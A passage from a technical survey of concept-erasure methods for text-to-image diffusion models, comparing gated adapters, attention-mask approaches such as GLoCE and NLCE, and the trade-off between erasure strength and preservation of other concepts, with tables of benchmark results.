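The smallest gated adapters take up very little storage. One SPM adds about 0.05% to the size of the model. A GRACE adapter for nudity takes 29.7 megabytes, so a hundred such adapters would take about three gigabytes. Gaussian Core LoRA covers 50 people with one shared adapter. The Gaussian Core LoRA paper contrasts this with MACE's separate modules, whose storage grows with the number of targets, but MACE merges the modules before release.

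The added generation time can matter more. Lyu and colleagues measured 3 seconds per picture plus 0.15 seconds for each installed SPM, so erasing 20 concepts doubles the time. However, an SPM trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4 also works on models derived from it. They estimate that erasing 20 concepts from five models and drawing the test pictures takes 24.5 hours of graphics-card time with SPMs, compared with 70 hours for ESD, which has to be retrained for every model.

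The same modularity makes the erasure easy to undo, which Tu and colleagues see as a general weakness of interventions during generation. Anyone with the files for a model that uses SPM or GRACE can delete the adapter and recover the original model exactly. If the adapter is linear and has no gate, the owner can prevent this by adding it to the weights and releasing only the sum. A gate can't be merged into the weights, as with AdaVD, so merging a gated adapter would remove the part that protects other concepts. Gated adapters therefore suit companies that run the model on their own servers, where users can send prompts but can't change the code.

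## Attention masks that confine erasure to part of the image

A gate that responds to the whole prompt controls whether an erasure happens, but not where in the picture. For "a portrait of Elon Musk and Amanda Seyfried", a gate on Musk's name opens, and the adapter also acts on the part of the picture that shows Seyfried. In *Localized Concept Erasure for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Lee, Lim and Chun (2025) instead aim to remove the target only from the region where it appears. Erasure often damages other regions too. In the test by Saha and colleagues, the bird beside an erased bench turned to wood.

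### Words or positions, training or generation

At position $i$ of the half-finished picture, cross-attention produces

$$o_i=\sum_j A_{ij}\,v_j ,$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the weight that the position gives to token $j$ and $v_j$ is that token's value. A token mask selects some of the tokens, such as those of "Elon Musk", and the edit changes only their keys or values. A spatial mask selects some of the positions, and the edit changes the output only there.

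A token mask already localises the edit to some extent. If the edit shifts the value of target token $j$ by $\Delta v$ and leaves the keys unchanged, the attention output at image position $i$ shifts by $A_{ij}\Delta v$, so the positions that attend most to the target change most. But CLIP's encoder mixes information between tokens, so the tokens for Seyfried in the example prompt carry traces of Musk that a mask over Musk's own tokens misses.

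Some methods use a mask only during training and release ordinary weights or modules that run without it. These methods avoid the extra computation of masking during generation, but they don't locate the target in each new picture. Other methods apply a mask during generation, so it can adapt to each picture.

### How an attention map becomes a mask

The weights $A_{ij}$ for one token, laid out over all positions, form its attention map. A common recipe averages the maps from several layers, rescales the result to run from 0 to 1 and applies a threshold. Here is a small example for the word "bench" in "a wooden bench and a bird", with four positions and a threshold of 0.5:

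| | Bench seat | Bench leg | Bird | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, first layer | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Attention, second layer | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Rescaled | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Mask | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Rescaling makes maps from different prompts and denoising steps comparable. But it always raises the highest value to 1, so the mask is never empty, even if the picture contains no bench. A method that rescales its maps therefore needs a separate test for whether the target is present.

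### Masks that only shape the training

Receler (2023) was an early method to use such a mask. It inserts small trainable modules, called erasers, after the cross-attention layers and trains them with an erasure loss like ESD's. It also penalises whatever the erasers add outside the target's region. If $e^l$ is the output of the eraser at layer $l$ and $M$ is the mask, the penalty over $L$ layers is

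$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}=\frac1L\sum_{l=1}^{L}\big\|(1-M)\odot e^l\big\|^2 ,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies position by position. The erasers can change the masked region freely and pay for every change elsewhere.

The penalty protects the area around the target in pictures that contain it, but it doesn't protect pictures of similar concepts, where the region that resembles the target may be the whole subject. In the tests by Amara and colleagues, Receler preserved related painters less well than ESD, which has no mask.

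MACE uses its segmentation masks, which outline the target in generated pictures, in the opposite way: they mark where the target's words must lose influence. Tu and colleagues, who adopt this loss for SuPLoRA, write it as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attn}}=\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\alpha_c\odot M_c\big\|^2 ,$$

where $\alpha_c$ is the attention map of the target's token and $M_c$ is the outline. The loss falls to zero when no position inside the outline attends to the target's name. It says nothing about the rest of the picture, so SuPLoRA adds the ordinary noise-prediction loss outside the outline.

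### GLoCE decides at every position

GLoCE, the method that Lee and colleagues propose, works during generation and doesn't use attention maps. It inspects the feature vector $x$ at each position of a layer's output and replaces it with

$$f(x)=(1-s(x))\,x+s(x)\,(Px+b),$$

where the gate $s(x)$ lies between 0 and 1. Where the gate is closed, the features stay as they were. GRACE's gate, in contrast, uses an average of the features over the whole picture, so it can't treat two people in the same picture differently.

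The matrix $P$ and the vector $b$ perform the erasure. From a few generated pictures, the program finds the main directions $V_t$ in which the target's features vary, and the main directions $V_m$ of some replacement concepts. It also records their average features, $\mu_t$ and $\mu_m$. Then

$$P=\eta\,V_mV_m^{\top}(I-V_tV_t^{\top}),\qquad b=\eta\,\mu_m-P\mu_t .$$

Read from right to left, $P$ first removes the target's main directions, then keeps only the part that lies along the replacement's main directions. The vector $b$ moves the result to the replacement's average, and $\eta$ sets the strength.

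The program sets the gate in three steps, also without training.

1. It generates pictures for a general term, "a celebrity", and subtracts their average features $\beta$ from the target's features. What remains is specific to the person, and its main direction becomes $v$.
2. It generates pictures of three similar celebrities, called anchors in the paper, and finds the largest value of $(v\cdot(x-\beta))^2$ in each. The maximum is more useful than the average because a face fills only part of a picture.
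3. It sets the threshold to the average of these maxima plus a safety margin, which is their variance multiplied by $\tau$.

With the default settings, the gate rises from 0.5 to 0.99 when the squared value exceeds the threshold by only 0.0025, so it probably works almost like a hard mask. Lee and colleagues' maps of the gate show it opening over the target's region across several layers and denoising steps.

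In the main test, each prompt named one person to erase and one to keep. The test used only prompts for which a celebrity detector had recognised both people with near certainty before the edit. The next table shows the results of erasing 50 celebrities with different safety margins.

| Gate | Erased person still recognised | Other person recognised |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0.7% | 74.8% |
| $\tau=0.5$ | 1.7% | 80.2% |
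| $\tau=1$ | 1.7% | 85.8% |
| $\tau=2.5$ (default) | 1.2% | 95.2% |
| $\tau=5$ | 6.5% | 97.8% |

The gate raises accuracy for the other person by about 20 points and reduces erasure by half a point. On the same prompts, MACE kept the other person recognisable in 81.8% of pictures and UCE in 20.7%.

GLoCE needs few examples of what to preserve. Lee and colleagues obtained 94.0% with one anchor per target and 96.0% with sixteen. Similar anchors worked better than dissimilar ones (95.2% against 90.5%). Subtracting the average for an empty prompt instead of the average for "a celebrity" reduced the figure to 87.8%, which supports the idea that a good detector must ignore what the target shares with its neighbours.

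The same gate protects prompts that don't mention the target. After GLoCE erased the 50 celebrities, 100 others remained recognisable in 88.4% of pictures, compared with 90.9% before the edit and 84.6% with MACE. For nudity, GLoCE reduced detections from 743 to 8, while MACE reduced them to 111. GLoCE's CLIP score on everyday captions fell only from 31.34 to 30.95.

### NLCE adds neighbouring concepts

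Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, argue that finding the right region is not enough. When the target is one breed of dog, a mask may also cover a similar breed. Their method, NLCE, first edits the text representations and then uses masks to remove any trace of the target that is left.

The first stage collects about ten neighbours of the target from Wikipedia titles. For Elon Musk they include Jeff Bezos and Tim Cook. If $P_t$ and $P_n$ project onto the spaces of the target and its neighbours, an embedding $x$ becomes

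$$x'=x-\beta P_t x+\gamma P_nP_t x .$$

The edit subtracts the target's component and adds back the part of it that the neighbours share. In the running two-dimensional example, the target is at $(1,0)$, one neighbour is at $(0.8,0.6)$, and both strengths are 1. Plain subtraction would move the neighbour by 0.80, and adding back the shared part reduces this to 0.48. The target becomes $(0.64,0.48)$, which is the neighbour's vector scaled by 0.8.

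The second stage runs the network once to find where traces of the target remain. It adds up the attention to all tokens that still have a large component in the target's space, which gives a gate $G$ between 0 and 1 for each position. A second run multiplies the attention to those tokens by $1-G$. If only one token is involved and both runs give it the same attention, a weight of 0.9 falls to 0.09, but a weight of 0.5 falls only to 0.25. The tokens therefore keep the most influence where they received moderate attention.

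The third stage turns the gate into a binary mask and sets the features in the marked positions to zero. This stage was rarely needed on pictures of dogs. On pictures of two celebrities, using the first stage alone changed the surroundings least but left part of the erased person's identity intact.

Shi and colleagues repeated the two-person test with three targets: Anna Kendrick, Elon Musk and Bill Clinton. These are averages over the three:

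| Method | Erased person still recognised | Other person recognised |
|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | 0.4% | 25.6% |
| UCE | 0.7% | 57.8% |
| MACE | 6.0% | 71.3% |
| AdaVD | 0.0% | 79.6% |
| SLD | 2.0% | 93.3% |
| GLoCE | 0.7% | 95.1% |
| NLCE | 0.4% | 94.7% |

GLoCE and NLCE are equally good here. With 150 prompts per target, they differ by less than one picture per target. The figures for GLoCE, MACE, UCE and ESD-u are identical to those Lee and colleagues published, so they probably don't come from new runs. SLD (safe latent diffusion), which steers the noise prediction away from the target during generation, comes close to both without an attention mask.

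NLCE's advantage over GLoCE appears with flowers and dog breeds. Shi and colleagues erased ten dog breeds at once and used a classifier to test the results. With GLoCE, the erased breeds were still recognisable in 78.0% of pictures and the other breeds in 78.3%. With NLCE, the figures were 26.8% and 91.9%. The results for ten flowers were similar. GLoCE's threshold may explain its weak erasure. If similar breeds produce values as high as the target's, a gate set to stay closed for them also stays closed for the target.

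It is less clear that NLCE's masks protect the other breeds. After Shi and colleagues erased a single breed, the others remained recognisable in only 76% to 79% of pictures, so erasing ten appeared to do less damage than erasing one. When there are several targets, NLCE checks whether the prompt names or resembles any of them and applies only the matching edits, so prompts for other breeds may run through the original model. Much of the preservation may therefore come from this check rather than from the masks. The accuracy for other breeds also stayed at exactly 91.90% when Shi and colleagues varied $\gamma$, which fits this explanation.

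### Editing only the target's words

Carter (2025), in *ACE: Attentional Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, uses a token mask. (The method is unrelated to the null-space method that is also called ACE.) The mask $m$ is 1 for tokens related to the target and 0 for all others, and a learned vector $g$ sets how much of each component to remove:

$$\tilde K=K\odot(1-mg^{\top}),\qquad \tilde V=V\odot(1-mg^{\top}).$$

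Other tokens keep their keys and values. If every entry of $g$ were 1, the target's key and value would both become zero, but Carter warns that this could unbalance the attention.

Setting the target word's key and value to zero can weaken other words in parts of the image where the target doesn't appear. Suppose two other words have an attention score of 1 everywhere, while the target word scores 3 where the target appears and −2 elsewhere. A zero key gives the target word a score of 0 everywhere, so its weight falls from 0.79 to 0.16 where the target appears but rises from 0.02 to 0.16 elsewhere. Because its value is also zero, this weight contributes nothing, and the other words lose about 13% of their influence across the rest of the image. Removing only some components of the key can reduce this effect.

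The method computes an initial $g$ from a formula and then fine-tunes it on prompts that describe the target in other words. Carter reports that it preserves other object classes better than earlier methods. The benchmark tasks come from MACE. Lee and colleagues note that earlier evaluations mostly measured preservation on prompts that don't mention the target.

Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026), in *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, limit how far the target's keys and values may move. They train the key and value matrices without any spatial mask. For a target token $c$ and an anchor $a$, such as "person", the two main losses are

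$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{push}}=\max\big(\cos(Wc,W_0c)-m_{\text{push}},\,0\big),$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pull}}=\max\left(m_{\text{pull}}-\frac{\cos(Wc,W_0a)}{\cos(W_0c,W_0a)},\,0\right).$$

The push loss moves the target's output away from its original direction and stops once the similarity has fallen to $m_{\text{push}}$. The pull loss makes the target keep a minimum share of its original similarity to the anchor, 40% by default. It starts at zero and acts only if the push takes that similarity below the minimum. Two further losses preserve the direction of the anchor's own output and the noise prediction for the empty prompt.

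A fixed minimum would suit some layers and concepts badly. Across 50 celebrities, the original similarity to the anchor averaged 0.48 but ranged from 0.13 to 0.88. A fixed minimum of 0.4 would force the least similar targets closer to "person" than they were originally. With the relative rule, the minimum ranges from 0.05 to 0.35.

Chatthee and colleagues tested these choices on concepts from the target's own category, none of which they used in training. They measured preservation with CMMD, which compares two sets of pictures as FID does but uses CLIP's features. Each of three changes gave a worse balance between erasure and preservation:

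- replacing the relative minimum with a fixed one
- replacing cosine similarity with squared distance, even after a separate search for suitable margins
- removing both preservation losses

The test removed both preservation losses together, so it does not show which one matters more. The result for squared distance is notable because cosine similarity ignores length, so it would not penalize a retained key or value for growing or shrinking.

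The most relevant ablation for mixed prompts varies which tokens are pushed. By default, the method pushes the target's tokens and the end token, which closes the prompt and summarises it. In example pictures, pushing only the target's tokens left the pose and background closer to the original, which is consistent with the end token carrying information about the whole scene. However, Chatthee and colleagues call the test exploratory and give no figures for it.

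### Cases that are hard to mask

A spatial mask cannot protect any of the image when the concept being erased is a painter's style. The style covers the whole picture, so a correct mask does too. The subject should be preserved, but it occupies the same positions as the style, so a method can separate the two only by choosing which features to change at those positions.

The evidence on whether GLoCE can do this conflicts. Lee and colleagues show portraits in which the sitter remains recognisable after they erased 100 styles. But when Shi and colleagues asked GPT-5 to identify the style, it recognised Van Gogh in 96% of GLoCE's pictures, compared with 95% before the edit. With NLCE, it recognised Van Gogh in 55% and still recognised other artists' styles in 97%. NLCE's first stage, which uses no spatial mask, probably accounts for most of the erasure. Shi and colleagues didn't test the stages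 separately for styles because they considered style not to be localised.

When GLoCE erases a person, it must put something else in their place. When the replacement was "a person", the erased celebrities remained recognisable in 9.7% of pictures. An unrelated replacement, such as "an object", or an empty prompt often damaged that part of the picture. Lee and colleagues therefore use the average of three dissimilar entries from a pool of related concepts, which reduced recognition to 1.2%. With a single entry, the detector recognised the celebrities just as rarely, but the model could then draw that entry in the target's place. If the pool contains other celebrities, the method would replace one real face with another.

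Neither paper measures whether the filled region looks plausible. Shi and colleagues measured LPIPS outside the erased face and found that NLCE changed that area less than GLoCE did for two of the three celebrities. Inside the region, a successful erasure may change little. After they erased "Alpine sea holly", the pictures still looked much like the original flower, but the classifier assigned them to other species.

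Attention maps can also spread onto neighbouring objects. In the bench example, if the bird stood on the bench and its average attention to "bench" were 0.50 instead of 0.20, its rescaled value would be 0.82, higher than the leg's 0.73. Any threshold that included the leg would then also include the bird. Coarse maps make this more likely. NLCE's gate has 32 by 32 positions, so in a picture 512 pixels wide, each position covers 16 by 16 pixels.

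An edit can also damage the attention map, as when SPM failed to erase "horse" and the attention to that word scattered over the background. NLCE may have this problem because it computes its gate after its first stage has changed the text representations. Even an accurate mask doesn't confine the effects of an edit, because later layers exchange information between positions. Zeroing the features of a bench can still alter the bird. Neither GLoCE's evaluation nor NLCE's reports how often a mask covers the wrong object.

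Newer transformer models process text and image tokens in one shared attention operation, so they have no separate cross-attention layer to take a map from. The weights from image tokens to text tokens still exist, but they are normalized together with the weights between image tokens. The text tokens also take in information from the image and from each other at each layer, so a mask built from attention to the target's words becomes less precise in later layers.

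Many methods therefore act before the streams mix. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) notes that closed-form edits for FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 change the initial text-processing layers. Chatthee and colleagues likewise edit a text projection layer in Z-Image, but show only example pictures for it. Z-Erase restricts its adapter to text tokens throughout the network. This is a token mask in the broadest sense, since it doesn't distinguish the target's words from other words in the text. GLoCE's gate should be easier to transfer, because it needs only a feature vector at each position. In example pictures from Stable Diffusion 3, GLoCE removed one of two people and preserved the other better than ESD did.

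## What preservation costs in removal strength

Any erasure method can preserve more by erasing less, so better preservation may just result from a weaker edit. A comparison between two methods is therefore conclusive only if one both erases more and preserves more.

### Comparing methods at equal erasure

Most methods have a setting that trades removal against preservation, such as the weight on a preservation loss, Z-Erase's tolerance or the threshold of a gate. Each value produces a different edited model, and plotting how recognisable the target still is in each model against the damage to other concepts gives a curve. One method is better than another if it does less damage at every level of erasure. If their curves cross, the better choice depends on how much erasure the owner needs.

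Papers usually report each method at only one setting, but at those settings some methods happen to erase a concept about equally. Upman and colleagues' tables include one such case, the removal of Picasso.

| Method | CLIP score for Picasso (lower is better) | Average FID for four other painters (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 29.06 | 0 |
| CARE | 26.99 | 4.7 |
| AdaVD | 26.99 | 6.1 |
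| SPM | 26.69 | 37.5 |
| MACE | 27.11 | 64.8 |
| SLD | 27.03 | 99.6 |

The five edited models differ by less than half a point in CLIP score, so erasure strength can't explain a twentyfold difference in FID. But all five erase Picasso only weakly, and their FID ranking might change at a stronger setting.

Which method preserves more at equal erasure also depends on the test. When Saha and colleagues erased everyday objects, UCE and MACE left the target recognisable about equally often (30% and 29%), and UCE kept other objects recognisable 11 points more often. When Li and colleagues erased ten celebrities at once, both methods left fewer than 2% of the targets recognisable, but MACE preserved other celebrities better by 17 points. Upman and colleagues point to UnlearnCanvas as a benchmark that evaluates both forgetting and preservation. However, a pair of scores at one setting doesn't show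 how a method's preservation changes with the strength of erasure.

### What a combined score hides

The harmonic mean $H_o$ combines erased and retained accuracy into one number. When Li and colleagues erased 50 celebrities, two very different failures had almost the same $H_o$.

| Method | Erased accuracy (lower is better) | Retained accuracy (higher is better) | $H_o$ (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
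| Concept Ablation | 64.0% | 75.4% | 48.7 |
| UCE | 0.0% | 31.9% | 48.4 |

After Concept Ablation, the model still generated most of the people it was supposed to remove. UCE removed all of them, but it also removed about two thirds of the people it was supposed to keep. An owner facing a legal complaint would therefore prefer UCE, while one worried about ordinary users would prefer Concept Ablation.

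The score also has a built-in exchange rate. Let $E=1-\mathrm{Acc}_e$ be the share of pictures without the target and $R$ the retained accuracy, so that $H_o=2ER/(E+R)$. After a small loss of erasure $dE$, the score stays the same if retained accuracy rises by

$$dR=\left(\frac{R}{E}\right)^2 dE .$$

One point of erasure counts as much as 4.4 points of retained accuracy for Concept Ablation, while for UCE one point of retained accuracy counts as much as 9.8 points of erasure. Nobody chose these ratios, and they change with every result.

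$H_o$ also covers only the two lists of celebrities. After RECE erased ten celebrities, its $H_o$ was 80.4, far above Concept Ablation's 52.2. But its CLIP score on everyday captions had fallen from 26.5 to 16.8, so its ordinary pictures no longer matched their prompts. Concept Ablation's CLIP score was 25.6. Sun and colleagues repeated the test and found the same pattern, with RECE scoring 88.9 on $H_o$ and 19.7 on CLIP.

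### A sweep of CARE's protection

The clearest sweep of a preservation setting varies CARE's shrinkage parameter $\gamma$. Smaller values protect the bank of retained concepts more strongly, and an infinite value turns CARE into AdaVD. Upman and colleagues measured the damage to Tom Cruise when they erased Bruce Lee, and to Anne Hathaway when they erased Melania Trump. In their larger main test, the unedited model's CLIP scores are 30.8 for Bruce Lee and 29.8 for Melania Trump.

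| $\gamma$ | CLIP score for Bruce Lee | FID for Tom Cruise | CLIP score for Melania Trump | FID for Anne Hathaway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (strongest protection) | 30.0 | 4.1 | 29.5 | 4.2 |
| 0.10 | 30.0 | 4.4 | 29.4 | 4.4 |
| 0.20 (default) | 17.2 | 6.5 | 21.6 | 5.1 |
| 0.50 | 17.3 | 7.6 | 21.2 | 5.6 |
| 1.00 | 17.7 | 10.1 | 21.0 | 5.3 |
| $\infty$ (AdaVD) | 19.0 | 11.7 | 22.3 | 6.9 |

Between the bottom row of the table and the 0.20 setting, preservation improves, with Tom Cruise's FID falling by 44%, and the erasure of Bruce Lee also becomes slightly stronger. Going from 0.20 to 0.10 lowers the FID by only another 2.1 points and undoes about 94% of the erasure. The setting with the best preservation, 0.05, leaves Bruce Lee almost as recognisable as before erasure.

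Erasure of Melania Trump fails at the same step, and the trade is even worse because about 95% of the erasure disappears for an improvement of 0.7 in Anne Hathaway's FID. Upman and colleagues say that larger values of $\gamma$ improve erasure more for Melania Trump than for Bruce Lee. But her score improves by only 0.6 points between $\gamma$ = 0.20 and 1.00 and is worse again with AdaVD, so the choice of $\gamma$ above 0.20 hardly matters for her erasure.

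CARE's formula has no such jump. Halving $\gamma$ can reduce the length of the component CARE subtracts from the target's own value by at most half. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the direction CARE removes contains 0.76 of the target at $\gamma=0.2$, 0.69 at 0.1 and 0.65 at 0.05.

The gate may help explain the jump. If CARE keeps AdaVD's maximum gate of 2, it subtracts the component twice. When the removed direction contains a share $r$ of a target of length one, the part left along the target's original direction is

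$$1-2r^2 .$$

This is $-0.15$ for $r=0.76$, which reverses the target, and $+0.04$ for $r=0.69$, which leaves a little of it in place. Even a small remainder might be enough for the model to draw a famous face. The match with the real settings is partly luck, since the effect of a given $\gamma$ depends on the length of the model's value vectors.

The sweep has no setting between 0.10 and 0.20, so it doesn't show how sharply the results change between them. There may be no setting that produces the midpoint of the two results, a half-erased Bruce Lee with an FID of about 5.5 for Tom Cruise. Each figure also comes from a small test with a single preserved person.

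### Safeguards that cost little

Another way to measure how much a safeguard weakens removal is to switch it off. In the appendix to *SPEED*, Li and colleagues switched off the gate in SPM, a competing method. They erased up to three characters and averaged the FID over whichever of Mickey Mouse, SpongeBob, Pikachu and Hello Kitty they had not erased.

| Targets | CLIP score for targets, with gate | Without gate | FID for other characters, with gate | Without gate |
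|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snoopy | 23.7 | 23.7 | 28.5 | 38.6 |
| Snoopy and Mickey Mouse | 22.9 | 22.1 | 35.0 | 57.6 |
| Snoopy, Mickey Mouse and SpongeBob | 22.0 | 21.0 | 42.1 | 75.8 |

With one target, the gate reduces the damage by 26% without weakening erasure. This is expected for prompts that name Snoopy, unlike the rise in Mickey's CLIP score that SPM's designers found.

With three targets, the gate prevents 44% of the damage and raises the targets' scores by one point. That point may reflect fewer unnecessary changes to the pictures rather than weaker erasure. Without gates, the adapters for Mickey and SpongeBob also act on prompts for Snoopy, so they change his pictures further after his own adapter has already removed him.

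Better information about what to preserve can also strengthen erasure. Sun and colleagues erased 100 celebrities with OCE and varied the number of everyday captions used in its general preservation term. Using all 30,000 captions instead of a third of them lowered accuracy on erased concepts from 4.5% to 3.4% and raised accuracy on retained concepts from 93.4% to 94.4%. The term averages over the captions, so adding more makes it more accurate without giving it more weight.

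Sun and colleagues also tested a version of OCE that preserves the retained concepts as a whole subspace instead of one by one. This stricter protection made both results slightly worse, raising erased accuracy to 4.5% and lowering retained accuracy to 93.0%.

### When a lower CLIP score means over-erasure

SPEED often leaves a higher CLIP score for the target than its competitors do. Li and colleagues defend this, arguing that the target is already gone at a moderate score and that pushing the score lower usually harms other concepts, which they call over-erasure.

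In example pictures of Snoopy, SPEED scores 24.2 and RECE scores 19.8, but RECE has replaced him with a landscape with no subject. For Mickey Mouse, the scores are 23.4 and 18.8, and RECE has drawn a generic person. In a study with 30 human judges, the two methods differed by less than one percentage point for each of the three characters tested. This is good evidence that a method can remove a concept completely and still have a moderate score, at least for cartoon characters in prompts that name them.

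Less evidence supports the claim that a lower score harms other concepts. RECE damages other concepts more than SPEED does, but the two methods differ in much more than erasure strength. In SPEED's ablation on Van Gogh, filtering the retain set and adding variations lowered both the target's CLIP score and the damage to other painters. CARE likewise erases Bruce Lee more strongly than AdaVD does while changing Tom Cruise less.

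The score also depends on what replaces the target. A cartoon dog matches the text "Snoopy" better than an empty landscape does, even if neither picture contains Snoopy. RECE's lower score may therefore reflect what it puts in the target's place more than how thoroughly it erases the target.

SPEED's erasure is not always sufficient either. When Sun and colleagues used it to erase single objects, a CLIP classifier still recognised cats in 0.4% of pictures and deer in 2.2%, but birds in 38.5% and airplanes in 57.8%. Sun and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, and the classifier's failure rates may be too high. If its answers were limited to the ten classes in the test, it could label an empty sky as an airplane or a bird.

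Testing one method at a range of strengths could show where over-erasure begins. At each strength, researchers would ask people whether they can still see the target, including in pictures generated from prompts that describe it without naming it, and would measure the damage to related concepts. Over-erasure begins where recognition of the target has stopped falling but the damage keeps rising. Researchers could also compute the CLIP score between the target's name and the original model's pictures of the anchor, which is the score to expect when the target is absent.

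Something like over-erasure occurs in CARE's sweep of $\gamma$, but it isn't visible in the CLIP score. As $\gamma$ increases from 0.20 to 1.00, Bruce Lee's CLIP score hardly changes while Tom Cruise's FID rises from 6.5 to 10.1, so the higher settings damage the preserved concept more without erasing more of the target.

### Push–Pull's comparison of eight methods

Chatthee and colleagues compared whole curves for their own method, Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring, with those for ESD, Concept Ablation, MACE, UCE, STEREO, SuMa and DUO. SuMa maps the target to a more general concept close to it, and DUO trains the model on preferences between pictures.

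The targets were four celebrities, four painters, four commercial characters or products (Mickey Mouse, R2D2, Grumpy Cat and the MacBook) and nudity. For each target, Chatthee and colleagues did the following:

1. They generated 100 pictures of the target and used a classifier or a vision-language model to check whether it was still there.
2. For celebrities and painters, they generated 25 pictures of each of 50 others from the same category. They compared these with the original model's pictures by CMMD.
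3. They made the same comparison for 5,000 MS-COCO captions.
4. They repeated the test at several strengths, for every method with a setting that controls strength.

Push–Pull's other settings were chosen on a separate group of celebrities. No method had access to the concepts used to test preservation. Methods that need a retain set received only the anchor, such as "person".

Push–Pull was on the Pareto frontier for celebrities, painters and commercial characters or products, meaning no competitor beat it on one measure without doing worse on the other. For nudity, it roughly matched DUO, which did poorly in the other categories. Chatthee and colleagues suggest that DUO can degrade a picture without changing what it shows.

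Withholding the retain set gives every method the same information and tests the unlisted neighbours that most evaluations neglect. But it also deprives UCE and MACE of their main protection, which an owner would normally use. The results therefore show which method does best without a retain set, and may not hold when a good one is available. The comparison also omits SPEED and removable modules such as gated adapters. Methods without a strength setting had only one chance to reach the frontier, while Push–Pull had several.

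In a smaller test on FLUX, ESD and Push–Pull erased the target almost equally well. Averaged over Barack Obama, Van Gogh and Mickey Mouse, the target remained recognisable in 0% of pictures with ESD and 1% with Push–Pull, but the CMMD was 1,512 for ESD and 240 for Push–Pull. UCE did worse than Push–Pull on both measures, with the target recognisable in 33% of pictures and a CMMD of 268.

### Whether better-preserved models give the target back

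An edit that spares related concepts also leaves intact many features they share with the target, so it might be easier to make the edited model draw the target again. Chatthee and colleagues tested this for nudity with two automated attacks. The table lists the models from best preserved to worst, with the share of attack attempts that succeeded and the CMMD on everyday captions.

| Method | First attack succeeded | Second attack succeeded | CMMD (lower is better) |
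|---|---|---|---|
| Push–Pull | 83% | 20% | 1.4 |
| UCE | 92% | 79% | 4.1 |
| DUO | 47% | 1% | 6.4 |
| ESD | 92% | 69% | 13.9 |
| STEREO | 8% | 4% | 139.5 |

STEREO, which is trained to resist attacks, gives the most consistent protection and does by far the most damage. Among the other four methods, how well a method preserves other content doesn't predict how well it resists attacks. Push–Pull preserves ordinary pictures best and resists both attacks better than UCE and ESD. DUO resists them much better than ESD and does less damage.

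These methods differ in many ways, so a better test is to make a single method more resistant to adversarial prompts and measure the change. Sun and colleagues did this with SPEED and their own method, OCE. They added a closed-form step of the kind RECE introduced, which also erases embeddings that would restore the target. They used two collections of adversarial prompts for nudity and measured FID on 1,000 captions.

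| Method | Nudity, first collection | Nudity, second collection | FID on captions (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPEED | 24% | 20% | 37.8 |
| SPEED with the added step | 1% | 0% | 39.5 |
| OCE | 12% | 5% | 38.3 |
| OCE with the added step | 1% | 0% | 39.7 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0% | 0% | 57.2 |

The added step nearly eliminates nudity on both collections and raises the FID by only about 4%. AdvUnlearn is similarly resistant but does much more damage. Strong resistance doesn't always require a large loss of general quality. But testing on captions reveals little about the effect on the target's neighbours, and a fixed collection of prompts is a weaker test than an attack adapted to the edited model.

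Figures from different papers shouldn't be combined. MACE allowed nudity in only 4% to 5% of cases on these two collections, but it failed in 55% of cases before any attack in a test by Chatthee and colleagues, who used different prompts and replaced MACE's usual retain set with the anchor.

### Costs by family of technique

The table below gives the most direct available measurement for each family of technique. Most rows compare a method with and without one safeguard, or at two settings. The row for null-space constraints compares two different methods at nearly equal erasure, because the constraint is harder to separate from the rest of the edit. The rows use different targets and measures, so they can't be ranked against each other. All but one of the measurements come from the method's own designers. The independent studies tested complete methods, so they don't show what each safeguard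 contributes.

| Family and test | Damage avoided | Erasure lost | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preservation loss: Z-Erase, nudity | More than 95% of the rise in FID on captions | 13 to 29 more detections of nudity (9% to 14%) | Jiang and colleagues, own method |
| Preservation term in a closed-form edit: OCE, weight on neighbours raised from 1 to 3, 100 celebrities | Retained accuracy rises from 89.6% to 94.4% | Erased accuracy rises from 1.8% to 3.4% | Sun and colleagues, own method |
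| Null-space constraint: SPEED against UCE, Snoopy | Average FID for other characters falls from 25.4 to 21.7 | CLIP score rises from 23.2 to 23.5 | Li and colleagues, own method |
| Removing only the specific part: CARE against AdaVD, Bruce Lee | FID for Tom Cruise falls from 11.7 to 6.5 | None at $\gamma=0.20$, about 94% at $\gamma=0.10$ | Upman and colleagues, own method |
| Choice of retain set: SPEED with filtering and variations, Van Gogh | Average FID for other painters falls from 48.2 to 29.4 | None (CLIP score falls from 27.2 to 26.3) | Li and colleagues, own method |
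| Gated adapter: SPM with and without its gate, one to three characters | 26% to 44% of the FID for other characters | CLIP score rises by 0 to 1.0 | Li and colleagues, a competitor's method |
| Spatial gate: GLoCE, two people in one picture | Other person recognisable in 95.2% of pictures instead of 74.8% | Erased person recognisable in 1.2% instead of 0.7% | Lee and colleagues, own method |
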